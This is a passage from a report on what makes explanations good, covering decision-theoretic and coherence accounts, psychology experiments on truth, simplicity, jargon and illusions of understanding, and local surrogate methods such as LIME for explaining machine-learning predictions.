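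In one example, Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross with him. Bob knows his lateness is one reason. He also forgot Charlie's birthday the week before, and thinks there is a 50% chance that this is another reason. While Charlie is out of the room, Bob asks Alice why Charlie is cross, but she has time to mention only one cause.

Bob wants to know what to apologise for. If Charlie is cross only about the lateness, he would rather not bring up the birthday. Harding and colleagues give each outcome a score:

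| Bob's apology | Charlie is cross only about the lateness | Charlie is cross about both |
|---|---|---|
| For being late | 1 | −1 |
| For both | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the truth is that Charlie is cross only about the lateness. The account then works as follows:

1. Harding and colleagues first imagine a *literal listener*, who learns only what the words mean. They count "because you were late" as true only if Bob's lateness really was a cause. It was a cause in both situations, so a literal listener would still think each had a 50% chance. "Because you forgot Charlie's birthday" would be true only in the second situation, so it would convince him that Charlie was cross about both.
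2. Alice works out how a literal listener would act on each answer. If Charlie were cross about both, mentioning the birthday would lead to the right apology and a score of 1. Mentioning the lateness would leave him guessing, for an average score of 0. So she would mention the birthday. If Charlie is cross only about the lateness, mentioning the birthday would lead to a score of −1, so she mentions the lateness.
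3. Bob is a *pragmatic listener*, who thinks about why Alice chose her answer. He realises that she would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered. When she says "because you were late", he concludes that it didn't matter and apologises only for being late.

The goodness of an explanation is the listener's expected score after hearing it, minus the score he could have expected without it:

Goodness(m) = Σ π(a | m) × R(a) − Σ π₀(a) × R(a).

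In this formula, m is the explanation, a is a possible action and R(a) is the score for that action in the real situation. π(a | m) is the probability that the listener chooses the action after hearing the explanation, and π₀(a) is the probability that he chooses it without the explanation. Without Alice's help, Bob would have been equally likely to choose either apology, so his expected score would have been 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. With her help he scores 1, so the goodness of her explanation is 1 − 0 = 1.

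Alice has told Bob something he already knew, which would normally break Grice's maxim of quantity. It still helps him because he can draw an inference from her choosing to say this rather than something else. If Alice had forgotten about the birthday, her words would still be true, but they would mislead him. Bob's inference depends on her being well informed and cooperative, and Harding and colleagues assume that she is both.

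The same approach can show why people explain the Challenger explosion by citing the faulty seal and not the oxygen. Harding and colleagues suggest that speakers who don't know what decision the listener faces cite the factor that would be most useful to someone trying to change the outcome in similar situations. Suppose 1% of shuttles have a faulty seal, all of them launch through oxygen, and an explosion needs both. Fixing a faulty seal would always make a difference, because oxygen is always present. Removing the oxygen would make a difference only in the 1% of launches with a faulty seal, so the seal is the more useful cause to know about.

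Understandability enters the account through effort: Alice chooses the explanation that best balances usefulness against the effort of saying and understanding it. In another example, two roommates, Charlie and Dana, have both drunk Bob's milk, and Bob wants to confront whoever did it. Under the scores Harding and colleagues choose, naming both is worth 1 point to a literal listener and naming only Charlie is worth 0.5. Alice will give the shorter answer if naming both takes her more than 0.5 points of extra effort. That answer is still true, but Bob may not find out about Dana.

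Two explanations can also differ in how easy they are to understand when they refer to the same cause. If a short circuit was the most noteworthy event of the year, "the short circuit caused the fire" and "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire" describe the same event. Most listeners would find the first easier to understand, but a listener who had heard about the event without knowing what a short circuit was might prefer the second.

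Harding and colleagues make truth part of the meaning of "because", but say that causes matter to an explanation's goodness only as a means to the listener's goals. Their formula can therefore give a false explanation a good score. For example, a warden might put a barrier across a mountain path because frost has loosened the rocks above it, and a hiker might ask why it is there. If the warden says "because of the frost", he will assume that the path is just slippery and walk round the barrier. If she falsely says "because of a landslide", he will turn back, which is the better decision.

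The result changes if the hiker also has to decide when to return, because he will need to know about the frost. Harding and colleagues allow for this by letting a listener face several decisions, each weighted by how likely it is. The more decisions the listener faces, the harder it is for a false explanation to help with all of them.

### Explanations that survive further questions

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, also judge an explanation by its effect on the audience. They call it successful if it gives people a *coherent* picture of how a program works, meaning that people don't later see the program do anything that contradicts the picture. They say this definition does not include correctness, and that faithfulness is useful but not necessary.

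Their co-author Yoav Goldberg had earlier worked with Jacovi on the papers that called plausible but unfaithful explanations a serious danger. The two positions are closer than they seem, because an unfaithful explanation will probably fail sooner or later if people keep looking for contradictions. The Northside explanation, for example, would give the lender's applicants a coherent picture until one of them moved house and was still refused. How soon an explanation fails depends on how much people test it. Jacovi and colleagues accept that people will have to stop testing at some point, and leave society or regulators to decide how much is enough.

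They give two reasons for not requiring correctness. People routinely accept each other's explanations without a guarantee that they are correct, and a completely faithful explanation of a complicated program is probably impossible. The first reason has the same weakness as the argument from people's explanations of their own choices, since listeners normally assume that such explanations are true.

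Their account is more convincing about true explanations that fail. Suppose a program classifies a cat in a photograph as a carnivore, and the explanation is that it detected whiskers. This may accurately describe what happened inside the program, even if the program misidentified blades of grass as whiskers. Someone who sees the explanation and the cat will naturally assume that the program detected the cat's whiskers, and will be surprised when it classifies a rabbit in long grass as a carnivore.

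Jacovi and colleagues think people fill such gaps by imagining how they would have made the decision themselves. They recommend saying what the program detected, what caused it to detect that, and what would have changed the result. Their example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. The fuller explanation is that dirt on its camera made it mistake a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign, so it drove too fast, and a bump in the road then threw it off course. Someone told only about the speed might think the car ignored speed limits. The researchers also recommend letting people ask more questions and correct their picture of the program as they go.

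Research on everyday reasoning suggests another reason why true explanations fail. Miller cites the psychologist Ruth Byrne's argument that people reason by imagining possible situations, not by constructing proofs, so an explanation has to fit the situations they have in mind. In experiments, participants read that if there was a lightning storm, there was a forest fire. When told there had been a storm, most concluded that there had been a fire. Far fewer did if they had also read that a fire needed dry leaves on the ground, because they could then imagine a storm without a fire.

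People can also dismiss a real cause because they know of another one. Someone who sees a wet lawn may conclude that the sprinkler was on, then change their mind when they hear that it rained, although both could have happened. A loan applicant may also doubt that she was refused because of missed payments if her brother missed payments and was approved. The explanation may be true, but it won't make sense to her until the lender adds that her brother had much less debt. The longer explanation is easier to accept here, which is a problem for measuring understandability by length.

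### Whether truth is a condition, a value or a by-product

Suppose a fisherman tells his daughter that tides happen because the moon drinks from the sea twice a day. She learns to expect each tide about fifty minutes later than the day before, just as the moon rises about fifty minutes later, and she never misses one. Theories in cognitive science disagree about how good his explanation is.

Hempel and Craver hold that an explanation must be true, so on their view the fisherman has explained nothing. None of the psychological theories is quite this strict. He satisfies Grice's rule of quality if he believes the story and has reasonable evidence for it, and Miller's condition if his daughter finds it likely. Harding and colleagues would call his statement false, because the moon's drinking doesn't cause anything, but their formula could still give it a high score.

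If truth is one value among several, the story loses something for being false and gains something for being simple and easy to remember. Miller treats likelihood this way when advising designers who want to gain trust. It is hard to decide how much truth to give up for how much simplicity. Harding and colleagues at least measure ease and usefulness on the same scale, but the relative weight of each depends on the listener's decisions and on the penalties the modeller chooses.

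The theories of Lombrozo, Harding, Yang, Jacovi and their colleagues mostly fit the idea that truth is a by-product of usefulness. On this view, the fisherman's story is good as long as it helps his daughter predict the tides. It would start to fail if she wanted to know why the highest tides come at both the new moon and the full moon, since the story gives her no reason to expect this. An explanation that includes the pull of both the sun and the moon would answer that question and many others. True explanations tend to be useful for more purposes than false ones.

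This is a good account of why people care about truth, but it doesn't show that they can safely ignore truth when a falsehood seems useful. Speakers rarely know every decision their listeners will face. The warden can be fairly sure what the hiker is about to do, but the fisherman can't know what his daughter will want to understand in twenty years. So even someone who values truth only for its usefulness has a reason to require it when an explanation may have uses nobody can foresee.

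## What experiments show about people's preference for truth or ease of understanding

The fisherman's daughter might or might not still call her father's story an explanation after learning that the moon doesn't drink from the sea. Philosophers usually settle such cases by their own intuitions. Psychologists have asked hundreds of people about similar cases, and have also tested which explanations people choose when they can't be sure what is true.

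### Whether people require an explanation to be true

Braverman and colleagues paid people online to read short stories about scientists. In one story, Dr Nikro posts calculations about how brain cells produce experiences of colour. Depending on the version, the scientist's text gives the true account of how something happens, a possible account, or an account that seemed possible until later work showed it was false. In some versions, only beings with unusual minds can understand the text, and in others nobody can.

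Participants rated how far they agreed that the text was an explanation, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). They knew they could say separately whether it was a good or satisfying one, so these ratings concern only whether they considered the text an explanation.

The researchers kept 259 of the 297 completed studies, because 38 came from people who had already taken part. They then divided the participants into those who had taken fewer than five college science courses and those who had taken five or more. These are the average ratings:

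| What the story said about the account | Less science training | More science training |
|---|---|---|
| It is true | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| It is possibly true | 1.31 | 0.97 |
| It seemed possible but turned out false | −0.14 | 0.09 |
| Understanding it would take a better memory and attention span than humans have | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Understanding it would take the ability to think in extra dimensions | −0.24 | −0.36 |
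| It is a text too complicated for anyone | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| It is a text about things too strange for anyone | −0.86 | −1.10 |
| It is a computer simulation too complicated for anyone | −0.61 | −0.37 |

People with less training rated the falsified accounts 1.43 points below the true ones, a statistically significant difference. But they rated possibly true accounts as highly as true ones. They seem not to need proof that an account is true before calling it an explanation, although they rate it lower when they learn that it is false.

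In the group with more training, the gap between true and falsified accounts was only 0.68 points and was not statistically significant. If this group didn't care about truth at all, chance would produce a gap that large about 22% of the time. Braverman and colleagues took this as tentative evidence that practising scientists do not require explanations to be accurate.

The evidence is weak because it rests on only 26 ratings of true accounts and 22 of falsified ones, and the ratings varied a lot. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the 95% confidence interval for the gap at −0.4 to 1.8 points. The study also used a strict significance threshold to limit false alarms across its 18 tests. With so few ratings, a gap had to be about 1.7 points to pass. The gap among people with less training was 1.43 points, so a group that cared about truth just as much as they did would probably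 also have failed the test with this few ratings.

The two groups also gave the falsified accounts almost the same rating, close to neutral. The gap between ratings of true and falsified accounts was smaller in the trained group mainly because its members were less willing to call the true accounts explanations, which doesn't look much like tolerance of falsehood. Braverman and colleagues also acknowledge that taking five college science courses does not make someone a practising scientist.

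Accounts that nobody could understand received the lowest ratings. People with less training rated all three kinds of these accounts well below true accounts. In the trained group, only the text about things too strange for anyone to understand was rated far enough below the true account to pass the strict threshold. The text that was too complicated for anyone to understand scored 1.5 points below the true account, but this difference did not pass the threshold, which again shows how little this group's results could establish.

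Three members of the team, Waskan, Harmon and Horne, followed this up in *Explanatory anti-psychologism overturned by lay and scientific case classifications* (2014). They concluded that both laypeople and scientists require an explanation to actually make its subject understandable to somebody, not just to be capable of doing so. In their first experiment, a scientist builds a model of what causes gamma-ray bursts. Participants were more willing to call the model an explanation if the scientist came to understand the bursts through it than if nobody had managed this yet or nobody ever could. Later experiments left the word "explanation" out of the story and then asked participants whether the claim that the model explained the bursts was likely to be true, with similar results.

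Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2018) point out a difficulty with these stories in *Explanation classification depends on understanding*. In the version where the scientist understands the model, he does so by detecting large-scale patterns in it. Participants may have thought that the patterns made the model an explanation, and took his understanding only as a sign that the patterns were there.

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo's own experiments used simpler explanations. In them, a vice president tells a company's chairman that a new programme will have a side effect. Earlier research had found that people are more willing to say the chairman *knew* about a harmful side effect than a helpful one, even when he heard equivalent information about both. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo found the same difference when they asked whether he understood the side effect and whether he had received an explanation of it. When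 they told participants how well the two people understood the side effect, the difference in judgements about explanation disappeared. Participants' judgements about explanation therefore seem to depend on their judgements about understanding.

None of these later experiments strengthens the finding about truth. Waskan and colleagues' models were equally plausible, so the comparison was only between understanding and no understanding. There is now fairly good evidence that people expect explanations to produce understanding, but very little evidence that scientists are happy with false explanations.

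### Whether people give up probability for simplicity

Outside an experiment, nobody tells people which explanation is true, and they often judge by simplicity. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) measured how much more probable a complex explanation had to be before people chose it over a simpler one. She counted an explanation as simpler if it had fewer causes. She used invented diseases so that participants couldn't rely on medical knowledge.

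Lombrozo asked students for the most satisfying explanation of why a fictional alien had sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. The alien could therefore have Tritchet's syndrome alone, or Morad's disease and a Humel infection together. Of the students, 96% chose the single disease.

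That might be good reasoning about probability, since having one rare disease is more likely than having two. In the next experiment, she therefore told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had Tritchet's syndrome, 268 had Morad's disease and 280 had a Humel infection. If the diseases are independent, the number with both Morad's and Humel is

268 × 280 ÷ 750 ≈ 100.

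The two-disease explanation was therefore twice as likely as the single disease, but 67% of students still chose the single disease.

Lombrozo found that the students behaved as if the simpler explanation started with an advantage of about 4 to 1. In this version, the frequencies gave it odds of 1 to 2, so multiplying by 4 gives odds of 2 to 1 in its favour, or 67%. The table compares the results with a group whose choices matched the probabilities exactly and a group with the 4-to-1 bias.

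| Odds of one disease against two | Would choose one disease if choices matched the odds | Would choose it with a 4-to-1 bias | Actually chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 98% | 94% |
| 9 to 10 | 47% | 78% | 89% |
| 2 to 3 | 40% | 73% | 61% |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 29% | 39% |

Only 18 students saw each version, so the individual percentages are rough, but overall it is clear that students took the frequencies into account and still needed a lot of evidence before they would give up the simpler answer. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason, because 69% of them solved a problem that needed the same kind of calculation, and those who solved it were hardly more likely to choose two diseases.

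The preference for simplicity could also distort what people remembered. In a third experiment, 108 students watched test results for 75 aliens at a time instead of reading the totals. About 7% of the aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms. When the odds were 1 to 2 against that disease, students who chose it later estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while those who chose two diseases estimated 8%. At 1 to 10, the estimates were 29% and 10%. Students who chose the simple explanation estimated the other diseases about as well as everyone else, so they were not just bad at estimating. Lombrozo concludes that settling on the simple explanation probably inflated their estimates of how common that disease was.

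In a fourth experiment, Lombrozo used the version with odds of 2 to 3 but also told students that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases. Only 17% then chose the single disease, compared with 61% before. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had less effect, and 46% still chose the single disease. So people seem to use simplicity largely as a substitute for probabilities they would otherwise have to work out. Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016) also reports that adults showed no preference for simplicity in a version of the task designed for young children, which had clearer numbers and causes.

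These experiments provide less evidence about ease of understanding than they may seem to, because "Treda has two diseases" is barely harder to understand than "Treda has one". Counting causes also may not be the right measure of simplicity. Lombrozo's review describes a study of patients with weight loss and fatigue. One explanation might be that a patient has a poor appetite and insomnia. Another might be that depression caused the poor appetite and insomnia, which caused the symptoms. The second explanation has three causes instead of two, but leaves only the depression unexplained. Participants favoured explanations with fewer *unexplained* causes, even if these had more causes in total.

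### When people prefer complicated explanations

Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues got a different result with explanations from real life. They took 24 answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of topics such as historical events and social policies. Participants gave higher ratings to the answers they considered more complex. Ratings also rose with the number of separate causes and with how true participants thought the answer was. *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, written by the psychologist Ulrike Hahn for the Psychonomic Society, describes a controlled follow-up in which participants read one cause, another cause, or both together, and preferred having both.

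Hahn thinks this is less surprising if an explanation is also an argument, because two reasons can make a stronger case than one. The choices also differ from those in the alien experiments, where Tritchet's syndrome already accounts for all of Treda's symptoms and a second disease would explain nothing more. A second cause of a war or a crime wave may explain something that the first left out.

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, explain the conflict with the example of a plane crash. Suppose that either a failed landing system or a failure of both the wings and the engine would have caused it. If each of these parts fails on 1 flight in 1,000, independently of the others, the landing system fails on 1 flight in 1,000 but the wings and engine fail together on only 1 in 1,000,000. The simpler explanation is 1,000 times as likely.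 Now suppose that witnesses saw black smoke coming from the engine before the crash. If a landing system failure would produce both smoke and a crash only 1 time in 10,000, while the double failure always would, the odds become

1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10.

The complicated explanation is now ten times as likely as the simple one, because it fits the evidence so much better.

Johnson and colleagues think people use simplicity to judge how common a cause is and complexity to judge how well it fits the evidence. They tested this with elves that might have one invented disease or two. On a scale from −5 (one disease) to +5 (two diseases), participants averaged −2.19 when judging which kind of elf they would be more likely to meet. Other participants averaged +1.41 when judging which kind was more likely to develop both symptoms, although they were not told that the two diseases were better at causing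 them.

The preference for simplicity should therefore weaken when causes are unreliable. It averaged −3.81 when the diseases always caused their symptoms, and −2.48 when each of the two separate diseases caused its symptom 70% of the time and the single disease caused both symptoms 50% of the time. The two separate diseases would together cause both symptoms 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so the two explanations still fitted the evidence about equally well.

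In their largest experiment, with 390 participants after exclusions, Johnson and colleagues compared how strongly people preferred simpler explanations across topics such as ultraviolet waves and volleyball teams. Negative scores indicated a preference for the simpler explanation. The average score was −2.76 for physical events with reliable causes and −1.22 for social events with unreliable ones, so people still preferred the simpler explanation of social events, but much less strongly.

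Later work also suggests that the preference for simple explanations depends on what people are explaining. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They strongly preferred one cause to two when explaining two independent effects, but only modestly when explaining a single effect that the two causes could produce together. Under a third arrangement of causes, they preferred the complex explanation. In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. On that view, people may accept a single cause for a rash but want more than one for a revolution.

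### Whether a sense of understanding is a sign of accuracy

Trout argues that the sense of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true. Braverman and colleagues cite his example of a text that explains how a species arose but is too complicated for anyone to follow, so it gives nobody a sense of understanding.

Trout attributes much of the feeling of understanding to two biases, overconfidence and *hindsight bias*. Hindsight bias is people's tendency to think, once they know how something turned out, that they could have predicted it. An investor who reads why a share price fell may feel that the fall was bound to happen, but might have found an explanation of a rise just as convincing. Trout concludes that the feeling is a reliable sign of understanding only when the explanation is accurate, and people cannot tell from the feeling whether it is.

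People rated their knowledge of devices lower after trying to explain how the devices work, which is some of the best evidence of overconfidence. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they first taught participants to use the rating scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, but had to explain only four. Other researchers have since found the illusion in experts and children.

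One rival explanation is that people misunderstand the first question. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it to a phone, not how short-range radio carries sound. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may rate their understanding highly because they know how to use a device. If so, their ratings drop later partly because they realise what the researchers meant. This misunderstanding probably can't explain the whole drop, because the participants had already seen examples of deep and shallow understanding.

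*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also overestimate their understanding because they feel they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI about. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, the psychologist Heck (2026) warns against seeing illusions everywhere. Every explanation in a complex world is incomplete, so a scientist who knows that an explanation has gaps is under no illusion. A cyclist who can't explain how the gears work is mistaken about her understanding only if she thought she could.

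*Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* used an international survey to compare people's confidence with what they knew. Over 70% of participants initially said that they could explain climate change, but only 41% then picked the definition and the explanation that scientists most widely accept. For healthy nutrition, initial confidence was also over 70%, and at least 63% picked correctly. Each question had three options, so a guess would be right a third of the time, and the correct answers include some lucky guesses.

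### Brain scans and technical words

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant details could make bad explanations more satisfying. Participants read about psychological findings such as the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. In some versions, the researchers added that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, a detail irrelevant to both explanations.

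*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the original experiment, which tested 81 people without training, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. On average, all three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the untrained group and the students, but not to the experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added.

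A later analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 people confirmed the effect among laypeople, although it was small. The related claim that pictures of brains are persuasive has weaker support. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* reports that several studies failed to reproduce it.

Väth and colleagues' own results were mixed. Between 2008 and 2022, they gave 887 biology and biochemistry students one version each of the curse of knowledge example. These are the average ratings, from −2 to +2:

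| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The neuroscience made the good explanation less satisfying and barely helped the bad one, so these students responded much as the experts had. But the students all rated the same example, and the results varied considerably from year to year. The researchers therefore ran an online experiment with 430 people and 18 examples. People at all levels of expertise preferred good explanations to bad ones, but the difference was surprisingly small. The neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, as in 2008.

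Technical words can have a similar effect in other sciences. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. One question was why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. A circular answer was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and release electromagnetic waves.

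Adding jargon to circular answers made them 0.68 points more satisfying on average. Complete explanations scored more than 1.5 points above circular ones, so the jargon made up a good part of the difference. The added jargon did not make the circular answers easier to understand. When jargon replaced ordinary words, people found the circular answers harder to understand but still found them more satisfying.

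Adding jargon to complete explanations made no clear difference to how satisfying they were, and replacing ordinary words with jargon made them less satisfying. Both changes made the explanations harder to understand.

Cruz and Lombrozo think readers notice the gap in a circular answer but assume that jargon fills it. In one example, burning scented candles changes "base excision repair mechanisms" and so leads to bladder cancer. A reader who has never heard of these mechanisms may still suppose that they connect candles to cancer. Participants did report fewer gaps in circular answers with jargon, which partly or fully explained why they found those answers more satisfying. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so participants can't have been learning anything from them.

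The advantage of jargon shrank when participants had to use the explanation. It fell by 0.41 points when they tried to answer a further question about the subject. It fell by 0.55 points when they wrote their own explanations, but an advantage of about half a point remained. Only 22% of the analysed explanations that participants wrote after reading jargon contained any jargon.

Experiments with circular answers show that an answer can become more satisfying without explaining any more. This is slightly different from Trout's claim about accuracy, because the experiments don't test whether people notice falsehoods. The circular answer "People make more mistakes when they judge what others know" is true but explains nothing. Lombrozo's alien experiments are closer to Trout's claim, because many students were most satisfied with an explanation that was probably wrong, given the numbers.

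### What people's preferences are evidence of

Braverman and colleagues point out that philosophers already rely on preferences when they test a theory of explanation against their own sense of what counts as an explanation. If those intuitions are evidence, asking more people should give better evidence, particularly when the philosophers' intuitions are unusual. This is a good reason to take surveys seriously as evidence of how people use the word "explanation". But even if most people called the Northside explanation an explanation, it would be no more useful to a refused applicant.

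People's preference for a feature is better evidence of what makes an explanation good if that feature usually accompanies truth, as simplicity often does. To make the complicated explanation ten times as likely as the simple one, Lombrozo had to invent a planet where most aliens had two of the diseases. Where serious faults and diseases are rare, a single cause is usually more likely than two independent ones. Johnson and colleagues argue that people's habits therefore serve them reasonably well in ordinary life, where they seldom know the probabilities. They may be right, but experiments with invented diseases can't establish how often the simpler explanation is true outside the laboratory.

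Trusting jargon can also be reasonable. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that readers may treat an unfamiliar term as a placeholder for something that experts understand. In several of their experiments, jargon made people more willing to defer to experts, which is often wise for someone who can't judge the science. But anyone can add technical words to an empty explanation, and the experiments with invented words suggest that readers won't notice. Preferring explanations with jargon is sensible only if the people who use it usually understand the subject.

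Explaining something can help people learn it even when their explanation is wrong. Lombrozo's review describes a study by Michelene Chi and colleagues in which 13- and 14-year-olds studied a text about how blood circulates. Some explained the text to themselves as they read, while others read it twice. Those who explained it did better on a later test, although their explanations were often incorrect. Chi and colleagues suggest that putting a mistaken idea into words makes the mistake easier to notice.

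## Explaining automated decisions, where the source can be inspected

Someone who explains a program's decision can check the explanation against the program itself, by changing an input and running it again, whereas the students who explained blood circulation to themselves could check their ideas only against a textbook. Researchers can therefore measure how faithful explanations of a program's decisions are, and how much faithfulness they lose when they become easier to understand.

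### Imitating a program around one case

Many programs that learn from data are too complicated for anyone to read. One way to explain such a program is to build a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates it. A *local surrogate* imitates the program only for cases similar to the one being explained, so it can be even simpler.

Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, built local surrogates for a program that predicts how much alcohol is in a drinker's blood. They illustrate the method with time. After a person stops drinking, the level rises while the body absorbs the alcohol and then falls. Suppose someone stopped 40 minutes ago and the program predicts a reading of 30. With invented numbers, the method works like this:

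1. Vary the inputs. Make up similar cases by changing one input at a time, such as people who stopped drinking 30, 50 and 120 minutes ago.
2. Query the program. It predicts readings of 24, 34 and 16 for these people.
3. Weight the results by closeness. A common formula is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance from the original case and σ controls how quickly the weight shrinks. If σ is 20 minutes, the original case has a weight of 1, the cases at 30 and 50 minutes have weights of about 0.78, and the case at 120 minutes has a weight of almost zero.
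4. Fit a simple formula, usually a straight line. The best line through the weighted cases rises by 0.5 a minute.

If all four cases had counted equally, the line would have fallen by 0.14 a minute. A reader would have concluded that this person was sobering up, although the program predicts that their blood alcohol is still rising.

When there are several inputs, the formula has a slope for each, and the inputs with the steepest slopes matter most near this case. Nugent and Cunningham's system listed these inputs and then used them to find a similar person in the original data. For example, the program predicted a reading of 26 for a man who had drunk 9.9 units of alcohol over 200 minutes. It showed the user a man with a reading of 21 and explained that he had drunk slightly less over a longer time. For someone who had drunk nothing, it listed only the amount of alcohol, because body weight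 and sex affect most drinkers' readings but not the reading of a person with no alcohol in their blood. A local explanation can therefore be shorter and more accurate than a general one.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made the approach standard with a method called LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". To explain how a program classified a text, LIME deletes words at random and watches how the result changes. For a photograph, it greys out patches. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises

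L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

Here L measures how badly g matches the program f on the altered cases, using the closeness weights π, and Ω penalizes complexity. For texts, Ω is zero if the explanation uses no more than a fixed number of words and infinite otherwise. L corresponds to accuracy and Ω to understandability, and LIME searches for the best compromise between them.

Ribeiro and colleagues call a low L "local fidelity". In this report's terms, the explanation closely matches the decisions on altered versions of one case. LIME would give no weight to living in Northside, because changing an applicant's address alone would not change the invented lender's decision.

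Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME more directly by using it on programs simple enough to read, so they already knew which words each prediction depended on. On average, LIME found over 90% of those words.

"Why Should I Trust You?" also tested whether LIME's explanations could expose a bad program. The researchers trained a program to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to look for snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the program, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. An explanation that highlighted the animals' faces would have been more convincing, but it would have hidden the program's reliance on snow.

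Explanations can also reveal problems that accuracy figures miss. Another program sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones and was right about 94% of posts it had not been trained on. But LIME showed that it relied on words from the posts' headers, such as "Posting". On ordinary websites about religion, it was right only 57.3% of the time. A version trained on cleaner data scored lower on the posts, at 88.6%, but higher on the websites, at 69.0%. People with no training in computer science were good at picking the better version after reading explanations of both.

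### What readability costs

Domingos (1998) measured how much accuracy people lose by replacing a complicated program with a readable one. He trained many sets of rules on different samples of the same data and combined their predictions by voting. Voting improves predictions, but nobody can read that many sets of rules together. He therefore used the combined votes to label a large number of made-up cases, and trained a single set of rules on these and the original data.

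Across 26 datasets, the single set of rules that replaced the vote kept an average of 60% of the accuracy that voting had added. For example, if an ordinary set of rules was right 80% of the time and the vote 85%, the substitute would be right 83% of the time. The substitute was also typically two to six times as complex as an ordinary set. Nugent and Cunningham cite the 60% as evidence that readable substitutes fall short. That figure does not measure how often the substitute agreed with the vote, and in this example the substitute is only two percentage points less accurate than the vote.

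In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) varied understandability and accuracy separately. They studied programs that recognise the scene in a photograph, such as a bedroom, and explained the results using 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed" and "pillow". In the version they considered easiest to understand, each concept was either present or absent. In the hardest, it could have any numerical value. They designed some explanations to match the scores the program gave to every possible scene, and others to match only its final choice.

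The table shows the average distance between the scores from the explanation and those from the program, so lower numbers mean a closer match.

| What the program recognised | All scores, easiest version | All scores, hardest version | Final choice, easiest version | Final choice, hardest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 4.20 | 0.93 | 7.13 | 15.08 |
| 16 broad types of scene | 2.95 | 1.26 | 12.59 | 9.81 |
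| Specific scenes | 4.12 | 2.20 | 60.43 | 23.80 |

In five of the six comparisons, the easier explanation matched the program less well. The exception was the indoor-or-outdoor program when the explanation was built to match only the final choice. A middle version, which gave each concept a probability, had a distance of 6.79 when built to match all of that program's scores, worse than both the easiest and the hardest versions. Easier explanations were therefore usually less accurate in these results, but accuracy did not rise steadily with difficulty.

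The study is weaker evidence about understanding, because Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test the explanations on people. They assumed, plausibly, that present-or-absent concepts are easier to reason with than numbers. The easiest version also used people's labels of what was in each photograph, while the harder versions used features from inside the program. Some of the worse match may come from that difference rather than from the simpler concepts.

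The choice of version also affected which concepts appeared as reasons in the explanations. One explanation of "bedroom" relied most on beds, buildings and pillows, with buildings counting against the label. Another relied on caps, buffets and saucepans. Typically, two explanations of the same specific scene shared only one of their ten most important concepts. A user who saw a single explanation would not know how much it depended on these choices.

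### When the two standards do not conflict

If a program is simple enough to read, as Rudin recommends, people can explain it faithfully without building a surrogate. A complicated program may also behave simply near a particular case, as the blood alcohol program did for people who had drunk nothing, but it may not do so near other cases. For example, LIME cannot explain why a program labels brownish photographs "retro" if it works by greying out patches, because the colour is everywhere in the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can at least measure how well its explanation matches the program and show users the result.

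Nugent and Cunningham thought they could avoid the conflict between understandability and accuracy by showing users real cases. A past drinker's reading, for example, is true and easy to understand however complicated the program is. But a true case explains a prediction only if it resembles the new case in the features that affect the program's prediction, and users may not know which features those are. Nugent and Cunningham's system used its local surrogate both to choose the case and to explain the differences. If the surrogate did not match the program's behavior, the system could show users a real person who was irrelevant to the prediction.

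A counterfactual explanation can also avoid the conflict between understandability and accuracy. Without summarising the rest of its formula, the lender can check whether $1,000 less debt would have changed a result.

### Whether surrogates are rationalisations

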